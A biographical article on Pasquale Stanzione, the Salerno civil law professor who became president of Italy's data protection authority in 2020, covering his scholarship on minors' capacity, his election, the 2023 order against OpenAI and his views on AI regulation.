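# Pasquale Stanzione: from civil law professor at Salerno to president of Italy's data protection authority

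## Education and academic career

Pasquale Stanzione (born 1945) is an Italian jurist. Since 29 July 2020 he has been president of the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante, or "guarantor"), the independent authority that enforces data protection law in Italy. Before his appointment he spent almost his whole career in universities, mainly at Salerno, where he held a chair of private law from 1980 to 2015. In July 2026 he represented the authority before two committees of the Chamber of Deputies, speaking about a draft decree to adapt Italian law to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (*Audizione del Presidente del Garante per la protezione dei dati personali*, 2026).

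Private law governs relations between persons rather than the state and its powers, which fall under public law. Its main subjects are family, contract, property and liability for harm. Italian lawyers also call it civil law because most of its rules are in the Civil Code of 1942. Much of a professor's work in the field is working out what each rule covers and how it fits with related rules.

Article 2045 of the Code, for example, covers a person who harms someone because there was no other way to escape a serious danger to themselves or a third party. The victim receives a fair indemnity set by a judge instead of ordinary damages. If a passer-by caused the harm while saving a stranger, the article does not specify whether the rescuer, the stranger, or both must pay. In a 1988 book, the Italian civil lawyer Bruno Troisi proposed an answer, which Stanzione discussed thirty years later in a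 lecture. The lecture appeared in Stanzione and Sica (2018), a volume of the law journal he ran with his Salerno colleague Salvatore Sica. Troisi argued that the victim claims from the rescuer, and the stranger must then reimburse the rescuer. He borrowed this solution from the rules on managing another person's affairs, which legislators wrote with money and property in mind.

Civil lawyers often have to borrow in this way because the Code covers property and contract at length but has very little on the person as such. A handful of its articles protect the body, the name and the image. These are personality rights, which protect a person's own attributes, such as name, image, identity, dignity and privacy, rather than things the person owns. People cannot sell their dignity as they could a house, and its loss has no market price. Since 1948, judges and scholars have added to these rights,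 mostly by reading the Code together with that year's republican Constitution, Article 2 of which recognises inviolable rights of the person.

In a 2013 talk on the legal historian Romualdo Trifone, published as *Romualdo Trifone* (2014), Stanzione touched on why protecting the person should be a job for private lawyers when constitutions also do it. In Trifone's view, constitutions protect people against the state, whereas the older charters of liberties were close to private contracts between authorities and populations. For a long time, private law offered the only means of recognising a person's essential rights.

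Data protection, a person's right to control how others collect and use information about them, grew out of the same body of thought, though it is broader than a right to secrecy. The Garante, which Parliament created by a law of 31 December 1996, enforces this right. Its main task today is to ensure that the handling of personal data in Italy complies with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and a national code of 2003. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Italian Data Protection Authority*, it examines complaints from citizens and can issue warnings, order an organisation to comply, restrict its use of data temporarily or permanently, and require it to correct or delete data. It also gives opinions on bills and reports every year to Parliament and the government. Parliament elects the four members of its board, the Collegio, for a single seven-year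 term. The board takes the authority's decisions and chooses the president from among its members. Like Stanzione, the first president, Stefano Rodotà, who served from 1997 to 2005, was a professor of civil law.

### Naples and Camerino, 1968 to 1979

Most of the dates below come from *Garante della privacy, Pasquale Stanzione eletto nuovo presidente*, a profile that the Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano published on the day Stanzione became president. It is the fullest dated account of his career.

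Stanzione comes from Solopaca, a small town in the province of Benevento. He graduated in law with honours from the University of Naples in 1968 and in the same year won a scholarship for advanced study in the law faculty at Camerino, in the Marche. Camerino was then becoming a centre for the study of civil law. Pietro Perlingieri, who would become one of the best-known Italian writers on the person in private law, arrived at about the same time. According to his *Curriculum vitae*, he won the competition for the civil law post there in 1968 and promoted a postgraduate school in the subject, which he directed until 1994. The scholarship may well have taken Stanzione into that school, though Blitz Quotidiano mentions only the faculty. There is clearer evidence of an intellectual connection, because in his 2018 lecture Stanzione named his own book on the capacity of minors and Perlingieri's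 on the human personality as two works that had influenced civil lawyers of Troisi's generation.

In the talk on Trifone, Stanzione acknowledged another teacher, Pietro Rescigno of La Sapienza in Rome. He described, in the third person, a civil lawyer trained in Rescigno's "school". Italian academics of that generation normally belonged to such a school, meaning a professor's circle of pupils. Stanzione argued that such a lawyer, if he has also read the legal historian Paolo Grossi, knows how much depends on discovering where a legal institution came from and how it changed. The description is most naturally read as being of himself, since he had opened the talk by confessing his own prejudice towards Trifone as a historian.

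His first posts belonged to a system of academic ranks that a 1980 reform largely abolished. In 1969 he became *assistente incaricato* in civil law, a temporary post in which he helped a professor with seminars, examinations and research. From 1971 he was *assistente ordinario* in private law, a permanent post with similar duties, filled by public competition. From 1974 to 1979 he taught in the Camerino law faculty as *professore incaricato*, with full charge of a subject but without a chair.

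The course was *Istituzioni di diritto privato*, which he taught for the rest of his career. It is named after the Institutes, the elementary textbooks of Roman law. The course introduces Italian law students to the whole of private law, usually in their first year. It begins with the law of persons, which covers who can hold rights, from what moment, and who can exercise them alone.

### The chair at Salerno, 1980 to 2015

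Stanzione moved to the University of Salerno in 1979 and became a full professor (*professore ordinario*), the highest academic rank in Italy, in 1980. He won the chair through a national competition in which a panel of professors judged candidates' published work. According to Blitz Quotidiano, he held the chair until 2015, the year he turned seventy, the retirement age for Italian full professors. Salerno's law journal still listed him as full professor of *Istituzioni di diritto privato* in the university's Department of Legal Sciences in 2014, when it printed his talk on Trifone.

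A shorter biography in English credits him with more than forty years as full professor at Salerno, but his dates in that post, 1980 to 2015, give thirty-five. Counting from his arrival in 1979 adds only one. The larger figure works if it includes his teaching at Camerino from 1974, or if it runs to his departure for the Garante in 2020. He kept a connection with the university after 2015, and the 2018 journal volume still lists him under Salerno, but he had retired from his chair by then.

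The two biographies also differ on his part in running the faculty. Blitz Quotidiano says he was president of the degree course from 1981 to 1984, while the English text says he was dean of the law faculty. A dean (*preside*) headed the whole faculty, whereas the president of a degree course chaired the council that organised the teaching for one degree. "Dean" is most likely a loose translation, since only the Italian account gives dates. The English text also swaps "institute" and "department" when it lists a department of civil law and an institute of civil and economic relations. Blitz Quotidiano lists a private law institute and a department of civil and economic relations, and the curriculum vitae of Livia Saporito, a jurist who taught at Salerno, confirms the department's name. He may still have been dean at some point, but the evidence supports the lesser office.

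Stanzione directed the Institute of Private Law from 1983 to 1992. Institutes were the traditional units of Italian universities, small groups of chairs in one subject that shared a library and budget. The 1980 reform introduced departments, which were larger and combined several subjects. From 1993 to 2000 he directed the Department of the Law of Civil and Economic Relations in Contemporary Legal Systems. The last part of that name suggests an interest in foreign law, as does his teaching of comparative private law alongside his main course. The other subjects he taught included family law, banking law, civil procedure and the law of notaries.

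Comparative law is the study of different countries' legal systems. Some of it sorts systems into families, such as the English common law and the codified law of continental Europe, but most of it is used to develop domestic law. Legislators look abroad for models, and judges and scholars use foreign concepts to interpret domestic rules. Stanzione's lecture on Troisi contains a small example. Italian law excuses a debtor whose performance has become impossible, but it is less clear what happens when performance is possible but would put the debtor in physical danger. Stanzione turned to the German concept of *Unzumutbarkeit*, which covers performance that nobody could reasonably demand. This gave him a category between possible and impossible performance, and he could then ask whether the Italian article on necessity serves the same purpose. On Troisi's reading it does, and the creditor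 receives an indemnity.

According to Blitz Quotidiano, Stanzione's work turned to comparative law almost from the start, always combined with a close knowledge of Italian law. This was useful training for enforcing data protection rules, because Italy's 1996 law implemented a European directive and the GDPR is a single text that lawyers from twenty-seven national traditions have to read in the same way. The link between comparative law and data protection is now commonly taught in Italy. In *La società della mercificazione e della sorveglianza*, a textbook on personality rights in an age of mass surveillance, Caso (2025) asks students how far comparative private law can resist threats to the person and how far it may contribute to them.

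Stanzione's most lasting creation at Salerno was probably a research doctorate that combined comparative and civil law. Blitz Quotidiano credits him with founding it, calls it the doctorate in comparison and civil law, and says it trained scholars in both disciplines. It also implies that he went to Salerno to found it, which can hardly be right if he moved in 1979, because Italy had no research doctorate until the 1980 reform. It is unclear when the programme began, and sources differ on its name. Saporito's curriculum vitae, on the website of the Italian Olympic committee (CONI, *Livia Saporito cv*, 2024), lists her as teaching Italian and comparative contract law on a Salerno doctorate in "comparison and rights of the person", and the English biography of Stanzione gives a very similar title. The programme may have changed its name, or Blitz Quotidiano may have confused it with a journal.

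That journal, *Comparazione e diritto civile*, has the same title that the news site gives the doctorate. Its founders registered it with the court in Salerno in April 2010, and by 2018 Stanzione was its director and Sica its co-director. The issue they edited that year has articles in Italian, German, English and Spanish on subjects from civil unions to copyright. Of the twenty-six scholars on the journal's scientific committee, six worked abroad, in Moscow, San Diego, London, Athens, São Paulo and Beja in Portugal, and another six, including Stanzione, were from Salerno. Saporito was also on the committee, so the journal and the doctorate involved some of the same people.

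### Work outside the university

Stanzione was a visiting professor and researcher in Paris, Barcelona, Madrid, New York and Germany. Blitz Quotidiano places these stays after 1971 but does not give their dates. He belongs to the Italian association of comparative law and its French counterpart, the Société de législation comparée.

He also practised law, as many Italian law professors do, and was admitted to plead before the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court in civil and criminal cases. Pleading there requires a place on a special register as well as ordinary bar membership.

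At some point Stanzione sat on the governing council of the administrative judges, who hear challenges to the acts of public bodies. The council manages their careers so that the government does not. At a typical meeting, on 18 November 2016, its agenda covered the choice of a president for the administrative court of the Valle d'Aosta, another presidency in Naples, and judges' requests to take on outside work (Consiglio di Presidenza della Giustizia Amministrativa, *Notiziario*, 2016). The dates of Stanzione's term are uncertain. Most members are judges, but since 2000 Parliament has elected four from among law professors and experienced lawyers. If he was one of those four, he served after 2000, and Parliament had already chosen him for a public office before it elected him to the board of the Garante.

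Stanzione kept writing after he retired from his chair, and according to the English biography he has produced more than 200 books and papers. Torrossa, a digital library of academic publishing, lists an article by him for each year from 2017 to 2019, on the family, judicial precedent and the legal position of old people. Parliament elected him to the Garante's board in July 2020.

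## His writings on the person, minors and privacy

Much of Stanzione's scholarly work is about how far people lawyers regard as weak, especially children, may decide for themselves. He took up the question in *Capacità e minore età nella problematica della persona umana* (1975), a book on minors' legal capacity, and was still writing about it in a 2013 article on minors and health.

Italian law distinguishes legal capacity from capacity to act. Legal capacity is the ability to hold rights and duties, which everyone has from birth. Capacity to act is the ability to exercise those rights through one's own legal acts, and it generally comes at eighteen. A minor can therefore own a house but cannot sell it alone.

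Parliament lowered the age of majority from 21 to 18 in March 1975, the year the book came out, but people under 18 still had no general capacity to act. Stanzione's objection would have applied with either age limit, because he opposed the idea that a minor should have no capacity at all.

### The case for a fixed age

There are good reasons for the traditional position, especially in contracts. A seller can check a customer's date of birth but can't practically check their maturity. If a sale were valid only when the buyer was mature enough to understand it, the seller would not know whether the contract was valid until a judge ruled on it, perhaps years later. *La capacità negata*, an Italian study of the denial of capacity, bases the age rule on ordinary experience, which suggests that an adult is aware and responsible. The presumption is sometimes wrong, since some seventeen-year-olds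 have better judgement than some forty-year-olds, but it lets everybody know in advance who has legal capacity.

A fixed age also protects the minor's property. A minor's contract is voidable, and only the minor's side can challenge it, for up to five years after the minor turns 18. The adult party remains bound in the meantime. If a judge annuls the contract, the minor has to return only what benefited them. The minor loses this protection only if they used some real deception to hide their age, and claiming to be 18 is not enough. Parents manage the child's property, but they need a judge's permission to sell or mortgage it, which the judge can grant only if doing so is necessary or clearly useful to the child.

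Suppose a boy of seventeen inherits a flat and a dealer offers him half its value. If the sale's validity depended on maturity, the dealer would go to court with evidence that the boy is clever. A fixed age of majority makes that evidence irrelevant, so unscrupulous buyers gain nothing by choosing the brightest minors.

### Stanzione's reply

Stanzione's reply concerned decisions about the person, so most of this reasoning can still hold where only property is at stake. He began with the history of the Civil Code. Its drafters in 1942 were writing for a society of property owners, and their rules on capacity were mainly meant for sales, loans, leases and inheritances. Under such rules, a minor is chiefly someone whose property another person must manage.

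The Constitution of 1948 then changed the priorities. Article 2 protects inviolable rights, while Article 3 guarantees equality and requires the Republic to remove the obstacles to the full development of the human person. In Stanzione's view, these articles put the person first, and lawyers must interpret the older Code accordingly. Neither article sets a minimum age, and much of a person's development happens before eighteen.

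Stanzione then argued that, for rights that concern the person, having a right cannot be separated from exercising it. With property, someone else can exercise the right for its holder without much loss. If a mother lets her son's flat and saves the rent for him, he is as well off as if he had signed the lease himself. But if she chooses his religion for him, it is hard to say that he has exercised his religious freedom through her. If a minor receives such a right at birth but may exercise it only at 18, the right is largely nominal until then.

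Taken literally, this argument goes too far, because a two-year-old has a right to health that somebody else has to exercise. The argument therefore needs the idea of capacity for discernment, a minor's actual ability to understand and judge a particular decision. Parents have to make the decisions a child cannot yet understand. Their authority shrinks as the child matures, and it may shrink much sooner for some decisions than for others. On this view, parents hold authority in order to bring a child to independence, so they can justify less of it as the child becomes more independent.

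The Code already had a test of actual understanding in its rules on liability. Under Article 2046, people who cause harm are not liable if they were incapable of understanding or intending what they did, and a judge decides this on the facts. A fifteen-year-old boy may therefore be liable for a fire he started, although he is too young to sign a lease. If judges can examine his understanding to hold him responsible, it is difficult to see why they should never do so when the decision is about his own body.

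Legislators have since moved towards the view Stanzione defended in 1975. A reform of family law in May 1975 required parents to take account of their children's abilities, inclinations and aspirations. A law of 2012 gave children the right to be heard in matters that concern them from the age of twelve, or earlier if they are capable of discernment. A decree of 2013 replaced parental "power" in the Code with parental "responsibility". Stanzione can hardly take the credit for all this, since the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) led many countries to make similar changes.

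Some later scholars have gone further than his argument requires. *Minore età e contratto*, a study of minors and contract, applies discernment, the right to be heard and the best interest of the child to contract law itself. It therefore rejects the rigid division of a minor's dealings into small everyday acts, ordinary administration and extraordinary administration. This is harder to defend, because the dealer with his half-price offer would again have a reason to dispute the boy's maturity.

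### A sixteen-year-old patient

A medical decision shows how far apart the two positions are. Suppose a sixteen-year-old girl's spine is slowly becoming more curved. Her surgeon recommends fusing several vertebrae, which would probably stop the curve from progressing but leave her back permanently stiffer. Her parents want the operation this summer. She dances seriously and would rather wear a brace for a year and then decide.

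On the traditional view, her parents decide, since they represent her and the surgeon needs their consent. A considerate surgeon will explain the operation and listen to her, but her disagreement does not prevent it. If she had turned 18 the week before, the decision would be hers, although her understanding would be the same. A traditional lawyer can reply that any age limit has this effect, and that the case for protection is stronger here than in a sale, because a judge can annul a bad contract but nobody can undo a spinal fusion or recover a year lost while the curve got worse.

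On Stanzione's view, the surgeon must first find out whether the girl understands what the operation would do to her movement and what might happen to her spine in a year. The surgeon must also find out whether she can weigh one against the other or is simply frightened of hospitals. If she can judge the matter, her choice has to count and her parents' role shrinks towards giving advice; otherwise they decide for her. The concern about irreversible harm also applies to operating against her will, since an unwanted operation is as permanent as an unwise refusal and she is the one who has to live with it. Being able to make this decision would not, however, entitle her to sell a flat she had inherited.

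Italian law is now between the two. Under Law 219 of 2017, on informed consent, parents give or refuse consent for a minor, but they must take account of the minor's wishes, depending on the minor's age and maturity. The minor also has a right to information they can understand. If parents refuse a treatment that the doctor considers appropriate and necessary, a judge decides. The law has no such provision for a girl who disagrees with both her parents and her surgeon, the case in which Stanzione's view would make the most difference.

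It also raises a problem for his view. Somebody has to judge her discernment, and the obvious person is the surgeon, who has already recommended the operation. Doctors and parents may find a minor mature only when she agrees with them. The surgeon also has to act now, while a court may not rule on her maturity until afterwards. With a fixed age, he would at least know whose consent he needed.

Stanzione's idea of discernment suggests examining the individual case as an answer. Discernment is a particular minor's ability to judge a particular decision, so nobody can settle it for all sixteen-year-olds, and age can only be evidence of it. This approach works better in medicine than in commerce, because a surgeon already has to talk to the patient to explain the operation, while a shopkeeper may never meet the customer. In medicine there is also usually no third party who relied on the decision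 being valid, as the buyer of a flat would. But the approach leaves uncertainty for a surgeon who assesses a minor's discernment carefully and gets it wrong, and it is of little help in an emergency.

Other countries have found workable versions of the idea. The Swiss Civil Code has long allowed minors who are capable of judgement to exercise strictly personal rights themselves, though they still need consent for most contracts. In England, people of sixteen have been able to consent to medical treatment since 1969, and in the *Gillick* case of 1985 the House of Lords held that a younger child with enough understanding could do so too. English judges have been much less willing to accept refusals, and in 1992 the Court of Appeal held that a court could override a sixteen-year-old with anorexia who refused treatment. Setting a fixed age for simple consent and leaving serious refusals to a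 judge would meet much of the traditional lawyer's concern about certainty. But it would give up part of Stanzione's principle, because minors would be free to accept treatment but not always to refuse it.

Italy has used a judge in this way for abortion since 1978. If a girl has serious reasons for not consulting her parents, or they refuse their assent or disagree with each other, a judge hears her and, within five days, can authorise her to make the decision. In other disputes over treatment, juvenile judges have also tended to treat a minor's self-determination as a guide, sometimes at quite young ages and with little theory to support it. Much therefore depends on who the judges are. Italian juvenile courts have long included lay experts alongside professional judges. Stanzione published an article on the courts' specialisation in 2015 in *Minori giustizia*, a journal on children and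 justice, which Torrossa lists among his works.

### Old age and other kinds of weakness

In a 1989 article on "the ages of man" and the protection of the person, Stanzione extended the argument beyond childhood. Italian law sets no upper age limit on legal capacity, so old people, unlike minors, have full capacity unless a judge decides otherwise. For a long time the judge's main instrument was interdiction, which removed an adult's capacity to act and put a guardian in charge. It treated a woman who could no longer manage investments much like a small child, even if she could still say perfectly well where she wanted to live.

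*Anziani, capacità e tutele giuridiche*, by Sciancalepore and Stanzione, is a book about old people, their capacity and the legal means of protecting them. If the ability to judge a particular decision matters for a girl of sixteen, it should also matter for a man of eighty-five. In 2004 Parliament adopted a measure with much the same structure, support administration (*amministrazione di sostegno*). The judge appoints an administrator and lists the acts for which the person needs help or representation. The person keeps the capacity to do everything else. Interdiction remained available for cases where this protection would not be enough.

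The same two jurists wrote books on assisted procreation and on transsexualism for the same series on family law. The adults in those books usually have full capacity, so the dispute is over how far the state may limit their decisions about their own bodies and identities.

Stanzione wrote repeatedly about people in a weak position, in books on the protection of weak persons (2005) and on minors and fundamental rights (2006), and in an article on the legal position of the elderly (2019). He argued that minors should be considered individually rather than sorted by age, which is in some tension with writing about "the elderly" and "weak persons", since these are also categories. A special regime for the old could easily bring back the presumption of incapacity that he opposed for the young. Support administration mostly avoids this because it depends on what a person can do rather than how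 old they are.

### Privacy before 2020

Stanzione's main work on data protection before he joined the Garante was *La nuova disciplina della privacy* (2004), which he edited with Salvatore Sica. The book is a commentary on the Privacy Code, the legislative decree of June 2003 that replaced Italy's first data protection law at the start of 2004. Zanichelli of Bologna published it, though Blitz Quotidiano gives the place of publication as Turin.

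A commentary goes through a statute article by article. Its editor needs to know the whole statute well but has less room to develop a thesis than Stanzione had in his 1975 book.

The Privacy Code suited private lawyers because several of its main rules came from their field. Article 1 gave everyone a right to the protection of their personal data, and Article 2 tied the handling of data to dignity, confidentiality and personal identity, which are familiar from the law of personality rights. Private organisations generally needed a person's consent to use data, so lawyers had to work out when consent was free and informed. Article 15 applied the Civil Code's rule on dangerous activities, so a company that harmed somebody by misusing data was liable unless it proved that it had taken every suitable measure to avoid the harm. The victim could also claim for non-financial harm. In 2018 the government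 repealed many of these provisions to make way for the GDPR, but the questions about consent and liability remained.

His two subjects overlap in the law on minors' data, where the GDPR sets a fixed age for consent. When an online service relies on consent, a child can give it alone from sixteen, though each country may lower the age to as little as thirteen. Italy chose fourteen. The traditional argument that a fixed age provides certainty is strongest here, because a website, unlike a surgeon, never meets the child and could hardly assess anyone's discernment. Stanzione returned to the subject of children online as president, when he gave evidence to Parliament in 2026.

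Some writings on privacy that could be mistaken for his are by Maria Gabriella Stanzione, a jurist at Salerno. She wrote the 2016 article "Il regolamento europeo sulla privacy", on the GDPR. The University of Salerno's list of her publications, *Maria Gabriella STANZIONE*, also includes an essay with Virgilio D'Antonio on freedom of expression and privacy in the courts, and a 2022 chapter on consent to the use of personal data in Europe. Pasquale Stanzione edited the collection containing that chapter, on the "private powers" of online platforms. He had been president for about two years when it appeared, so it is not evidence of what he knew before his election.

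Without these, privacy makes up a small part of his output. Of the eight books that Blitz Quotidiano picked out in 2020, only the 2004 commentary is about privacy. The four articles from 2015 to 2019 that Torrossa lists and his 2018 lecture on Troisi are on other subjects. These are selections from a much longer list, so they cannot give an exact share, but they all suggest it is small. Personality rights in general would account for more, since he wrote a great deal about the person, including a 2001 book on the reform of the civil registers, where the state records births, marriages and deaths.

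Since 2018 Italian law has required candidates for the Garante's board to have proven experience in data protection, particularly in its legal or computing aspects. Stanzione can reasonably claim to meet this requirement on the legal side, because he was an editor of a commentary on the Privacy Code and had worked on personality rights for decades. But he was much less of a specialist than Stefano Rodotà, the Garante's first president, who had published a book on computers and social control in 1973. Stanzione was strongest in the parts of the subject that come from private law, such as consent, capacity and compensation. His main publications before 2020 show little sign of comparable work on data security or automated decisions.

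## Election in 2020 and his positions as president

The Senate elected Stanzione to the Garante's board on 14 July 2020, and the four members of the new board chose him as their president on 29 July.

### How Parliament chooses the board

The Senate and the Chamber of Deputies each elect two of the board's four members for a single seven-year term. The Senate's September 2019 briefing *Misure urgenti per assicurare la continuità delle funzioni del Collegio del Garante* sets out the rules. Candidates apply in response to a notice that must appear at least sixty days before the vote, and their CVs go online. Members may not do other professional work, even unpaid, or hold elected office. The president earns as much as the first president of the Court of Cassation, and the other members earn two-thirds of that.

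Each chamber uses a "limited vote", in which members name fewer candidates than there are seats. With two seats to fill, each deputy or senator names one candidate, so the opposition can normally win a seat. If the government's side has 55 of 100 votes and divides them evenly between two candidates, they receive 28 and 27, and an opposition candidate with 45 beats both. The government's side can be sure of both seats only with more than two-thirds of the votes.

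The four members then elect a president and a vice-president from among themselves. They can easily split two against two, in which case the presidency goes to the oldest candidate, according to a press item from early 2020 on the website of the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali. The item named two favourites, Ignazio La Russa, a right-wing politician who became president of the Senate in 2022, and the slightly older Stanzione.

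### A vote thirteen months late

The term of the previous board, led by Antonello Soro, ended on 19 June 2019. A board whose term has expired may continue for sixty days, in this case until 17 August. Ten days before that deadline, Giuseppe Conte's government issued a decree that gave the board up to sixty more days. According to the Senato della Repubblica's *Conversione in legge del decreto-legge 7 agosto 2019, n. 75* (2019), the decree restricted the board to routine business and acts that could not wait. A Senate committee voted unanimously to extend the limit to the end of the year, and later decrees extended it again.

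Soro blamed the delay first on a government crisis and then on the health emergency, in a farewell address that the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (2020) sent to Parliament with its report for 2019. The League left Conte's coalition in August 2019, but Conte had a new government by September, and the pandemic did not reach Italy until the following February. Neither event fully explains the delay between September and February. Shortly before the vote, Blitz Quotidiano's *Autorità, Privacy e Comunicazioni* reported four postponements.

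Such delays are common in Italy. Becchi (2026), in *I ritardi nelle nomine alle autorità indipendenti*, found that all nine authorities examined had renewed their leadership late at least once in twelve years. The government usually caused most of the delay where it had a formal role in appointments. It has no such role in choosing the Garante's board, so Parliament was responsible for this delay.

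The old board kept enforcing the law despite the restrictions on it. Panetta (2020), in *Notes from the IAPP Europe, 7 Aug. 2020*, listed fines of €11.5 million, €27.8 million and €18 million in the previous six months. The delay may have affected who was elected more than it affected enforcement. In June 2019 the Five Star Movement and the League had a majority in Parliament, but by July 2020 the centre-left Democratic Party (PD) had replaced the League in government. Italian press accounts generally describe Stanzione as the PD's choice.

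### The votes and the parties

The Senate elected Agostino Ghiglia with 123 votes and Stanzione with 121. The Chamber elected Guido Scorza with 237 and Ginevra Cerrina Feroni with 209. Dario Parrini, a PD senator, gave these figures in November 2025, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Report case, Privacy Guarantor President Stanzione*.

Members of Parliament vote on appointments by secret ballot, so nobody can establish exactly which parties backed whom. Press accounts usually link Scorza, a technology lawyer, to the Five Star Movement, Cerrina Feroni, a law professor, to the League, and Ghiglia, a former member of Parliament, to Brothers of Italy, Giorgia Meloni's party. This would give each side one of the board seats filled by each chamber, as a limited vote tends to do. QdNapoli's *Scontro politico sul Garante della privacy* (2025) reported that when opposition parties called for the board's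 removal that year, Meloni, by then prime minister, replied that they had appointed it themselves. According to the usual press accounts, this was true of two of the four members, including the president.

Parrini objected that none of the four had won votes from even 40 per cent of those entitled to vote. He wanted a minimum of three-fifths, the same as for Constitutional Court judges elected by Parliament. His figures are correct, but they are largely a result of the limited vote. If each senator names one candidate, two winners cannot both get more than half the votes. Ghiglia and Stanzione together received 244 votes, about three-quarters of the Senate.

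A three-fifths rule would therefore require a different ballot, perhaps a separate one for each seat. The rule would prevent either side from choosing a member on its own, and might favour candidates with weaker party ties. It could also make delays worse. Under such a rule, Parliament left a seat on the Constitutional Court empty from November 2023 to February 2025.

The board's vote on 29 July was unanimous, Blitz Quotidiano reported. This is weaker evidence of broad support than it seems, because the International Association of Privacy Professionals had already reported in *Italian Parliament appoints Garante board members* that members were likely to choose Stanzione for his seniority. If the tie rule applied, two opponents could not have stopped him without winning over a third member.

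### The objection to party appointments

Italians call the sharing out of public posts among political parties *lottizzazione*, from the word for dividing land into plots. Before the 2020 vote, Blitz Quotidiano described the practice as a nightmare and asked parliamentary committees to question candidates in public. Critics had raised similar objections when Parliament elected Soro's board in 2012, complaining about the lack of public discussion and about members who were not specialists in data protection, according to IAPP's *Parliament appoints new Garante board* (2012). Two of the board's four members, including Soro, were former members of Parliament.

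The rules have improved since then. Candidates have been required to have experience since 2018, and their CVs are now published. But the law does not require a hearing, and party leaders can still agree on the names in private. If members of Parliament already know whom they will vote for, an open call for candidates has little effect.

One argument for having Parliament elect the board is that the Garante supervises ministries, the police and the tax authorities as well as companies, so a government that appointed the board would be choosing its own supervisor. The limited vote also gives the opposition a say. Members serve for seven years, longer than Parliament's five-year term, and because they cannot be re-elected, they have less reason to please the parties that chose them.

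The GDPR allows a country's parliament to elect the members of its data protection authority. It also allows the government, the head of state or an independent body to appoint them, provided that the procedure is transparent. In judgments against Germany, Austria and Hungary between 2010 and 2014, the EU's Court of Justice focused mainly on whether authorities could work without outside influence. *Sull'indipendenza del Garante Privacy*, a paper by the Italian digital rights group Progetto Winston Smith, concludes from these cases that the form of appointment matters less than the guarantees that follow it. In the Hungarian case, the government had ended a commissioner's term early. Protection against early dismissal also makes it hard for a new majority to remove a board it dislikes.

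Parties also influence appointments made by the government. In November 2026 the government's candidate to lead Italy's anti-corruption authority, a former League deputy, withdrew after a dispute over his independence, as Becchi reported. The government then proposed a former university rector. Open scrutiny helped in this case, which supports the request for public hearings at the Garante more than taking the choice away from Parliament.

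### What the president can do alone

The board as a whole adopts the Garante's orders, fines and formal opinions. The president represents the authority, calls the board's meetings, sets their agenda and has the deciding vote in a tie, which can matter a great deal on a board of four. The president also gives the annual address and usually speaks for the authority before parliamentary committees, so these statements are better evidence of Stanzione's own views than a fine decided by the whole board.

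The president may act in the board's place only when a measure is too urgent to wait for a meeting, under Article 5(8) of the Garante's Regulation 1 of 2000, which governs how its office works. The board must ratify the measure at its next meeting, which must be held within thirty days. If the board does not ratify it, the measure loses its effect from the moment the president adopted it.

Stanzione used this power on 30 March 2023 against OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. His order, issued under the GDPR, took effect immediately and provisionally limited the company's use of the personal data of people in Italy.

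The order gave several grounds. OpenAI did not inform the people whose data it collected, and there appeared to be no legal basis for gathering huge amounts of personal data to train the model. Some of ChatGPT's statements about people were false. OpenAI's terms reserved the service for users over thirteen, but the company did not check users' ages. The order also mentioned a data breach ten days earlier that had exposed some users' conversations and payment details.

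Stanzione made the initial decision to order OpenAI to stop processing data, and the company responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. The board ratified the order in April, and on 11 April it listed the changes OpenAI had to make before the limitation could end. They included a notice explaining how it used data for training, a way for people to object, and an age check. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April.

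In December 2024, the Garante announced that it had fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and, according to press reports, annulled it a year later. Italian law allows such a ruling to be challenged only on points of law, before the Court of Cassation.

### What he thinks technology threatens

Stanzione gave his first annual address on 2 July 2021. Its title was *Tecnica, protezione dei dati e nuove vulnerabilità* ("Technology, data protection and new vulnerabilities"), and he told Parliament that it marked out the horizon of the board's whole term (Stanzione, 2021). Vulnerability was already a central subject of his academic work.

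Two years later he connected vulnerability with power over information. His July 2023 address, *Relazione annuale 2022 Discorso del Presidente* (Stanzione, 2023), described data protection as a powerful means of redistributing that power, as people risk becoming ever more vulnerable to it. An online lender, for instance, may know an applicant's income, address and spending habits, while the applicant does not know why it refused a loan. Rights to see the data, correct it and contest an automated refusal reduce this imbalance. On this view, even a healthy adult of forty can be in a weak position, because the weakness comes from the relationship with the lender, not from age or ability.

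Stanzione said that the older right "to be let alone" was traditionally bourgeois, and that an earlier generation had needed to make privacy democratic. A person with a large house and a good lawyer could keep others out fairly well, but someone who has to give personal details to a landlord, an employer and a benefits office needs rights over what happens to the information afterwards. In his view, the task now is to use data protection to make digital development inclusive and centred on people.

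In his address of 2 July 2026, Stanzione called AI a "new infrastructure of power" and the main ground of geopolitical competition, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reported. He linked the race for technological supremacy to a new idea of sovereignty and said that AI's strategic role was growing as wars multiplied.

Stanzione also discussed what he called cognitive war, which targets what people believe. He argued that democracies are at a disadvantage against autocracies because they must protect pluralism and cannot allow algorithms to manipulate information. An autocratic government can flood a rival's social media with invented stories while controlling what its own citizens read. A democracy that copied these methods would, in his words, betray itself. He may overstate the disadvantage, since citizens with access to independent newspapers can more easily expose a false story.

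The Garante's report that he presented that day also covered deepfakes, AI in schools, "relational AI" (chatbots that act as companions), aggressive telemarketing, workers' rights and health data, according to Radio Radicale's *Presentazione della relazione dell'Autorità Garante per la protezione dei dati personali 2025* (2026). Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Privacy* reports that he also asked Parliament to fill a vacant seat on the board and called data protection a precondition of freedom and democracy.

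### What he asks of the law

In the 2023 address Stanzione called for a "statute" for new technologies that would be ethical as well as legal. He meant a general set of principles more than a single act of Parliament. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted the next year, left each country to decide who would enforce it. In March 2024 Stanzione proposed the Garante for that role, citing its expertise and independence. Italy's AI law of September 2025 instead gave the role to two bodies closer to the government, the Agency for Digital Italy and the National Cybersecurity Agency. His argument about independence was reasonable, because public offices use AI too, but much of the Act concerns product safety, in which the Garante has less experience.

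In May 2026, Stanzione gave evidence to Parliament on the digital omnibus, a proposal to simplify digital law that the European Commission had published in November 2025. It would narrow the definition of personal data, so that information about a person would not count as personal for an organisation that had no reasonable means of identifying them. It would also make it clearer that companies can train AI on personal data without consent if they have a legitimate interest that outweighs the effect on the people concerned.

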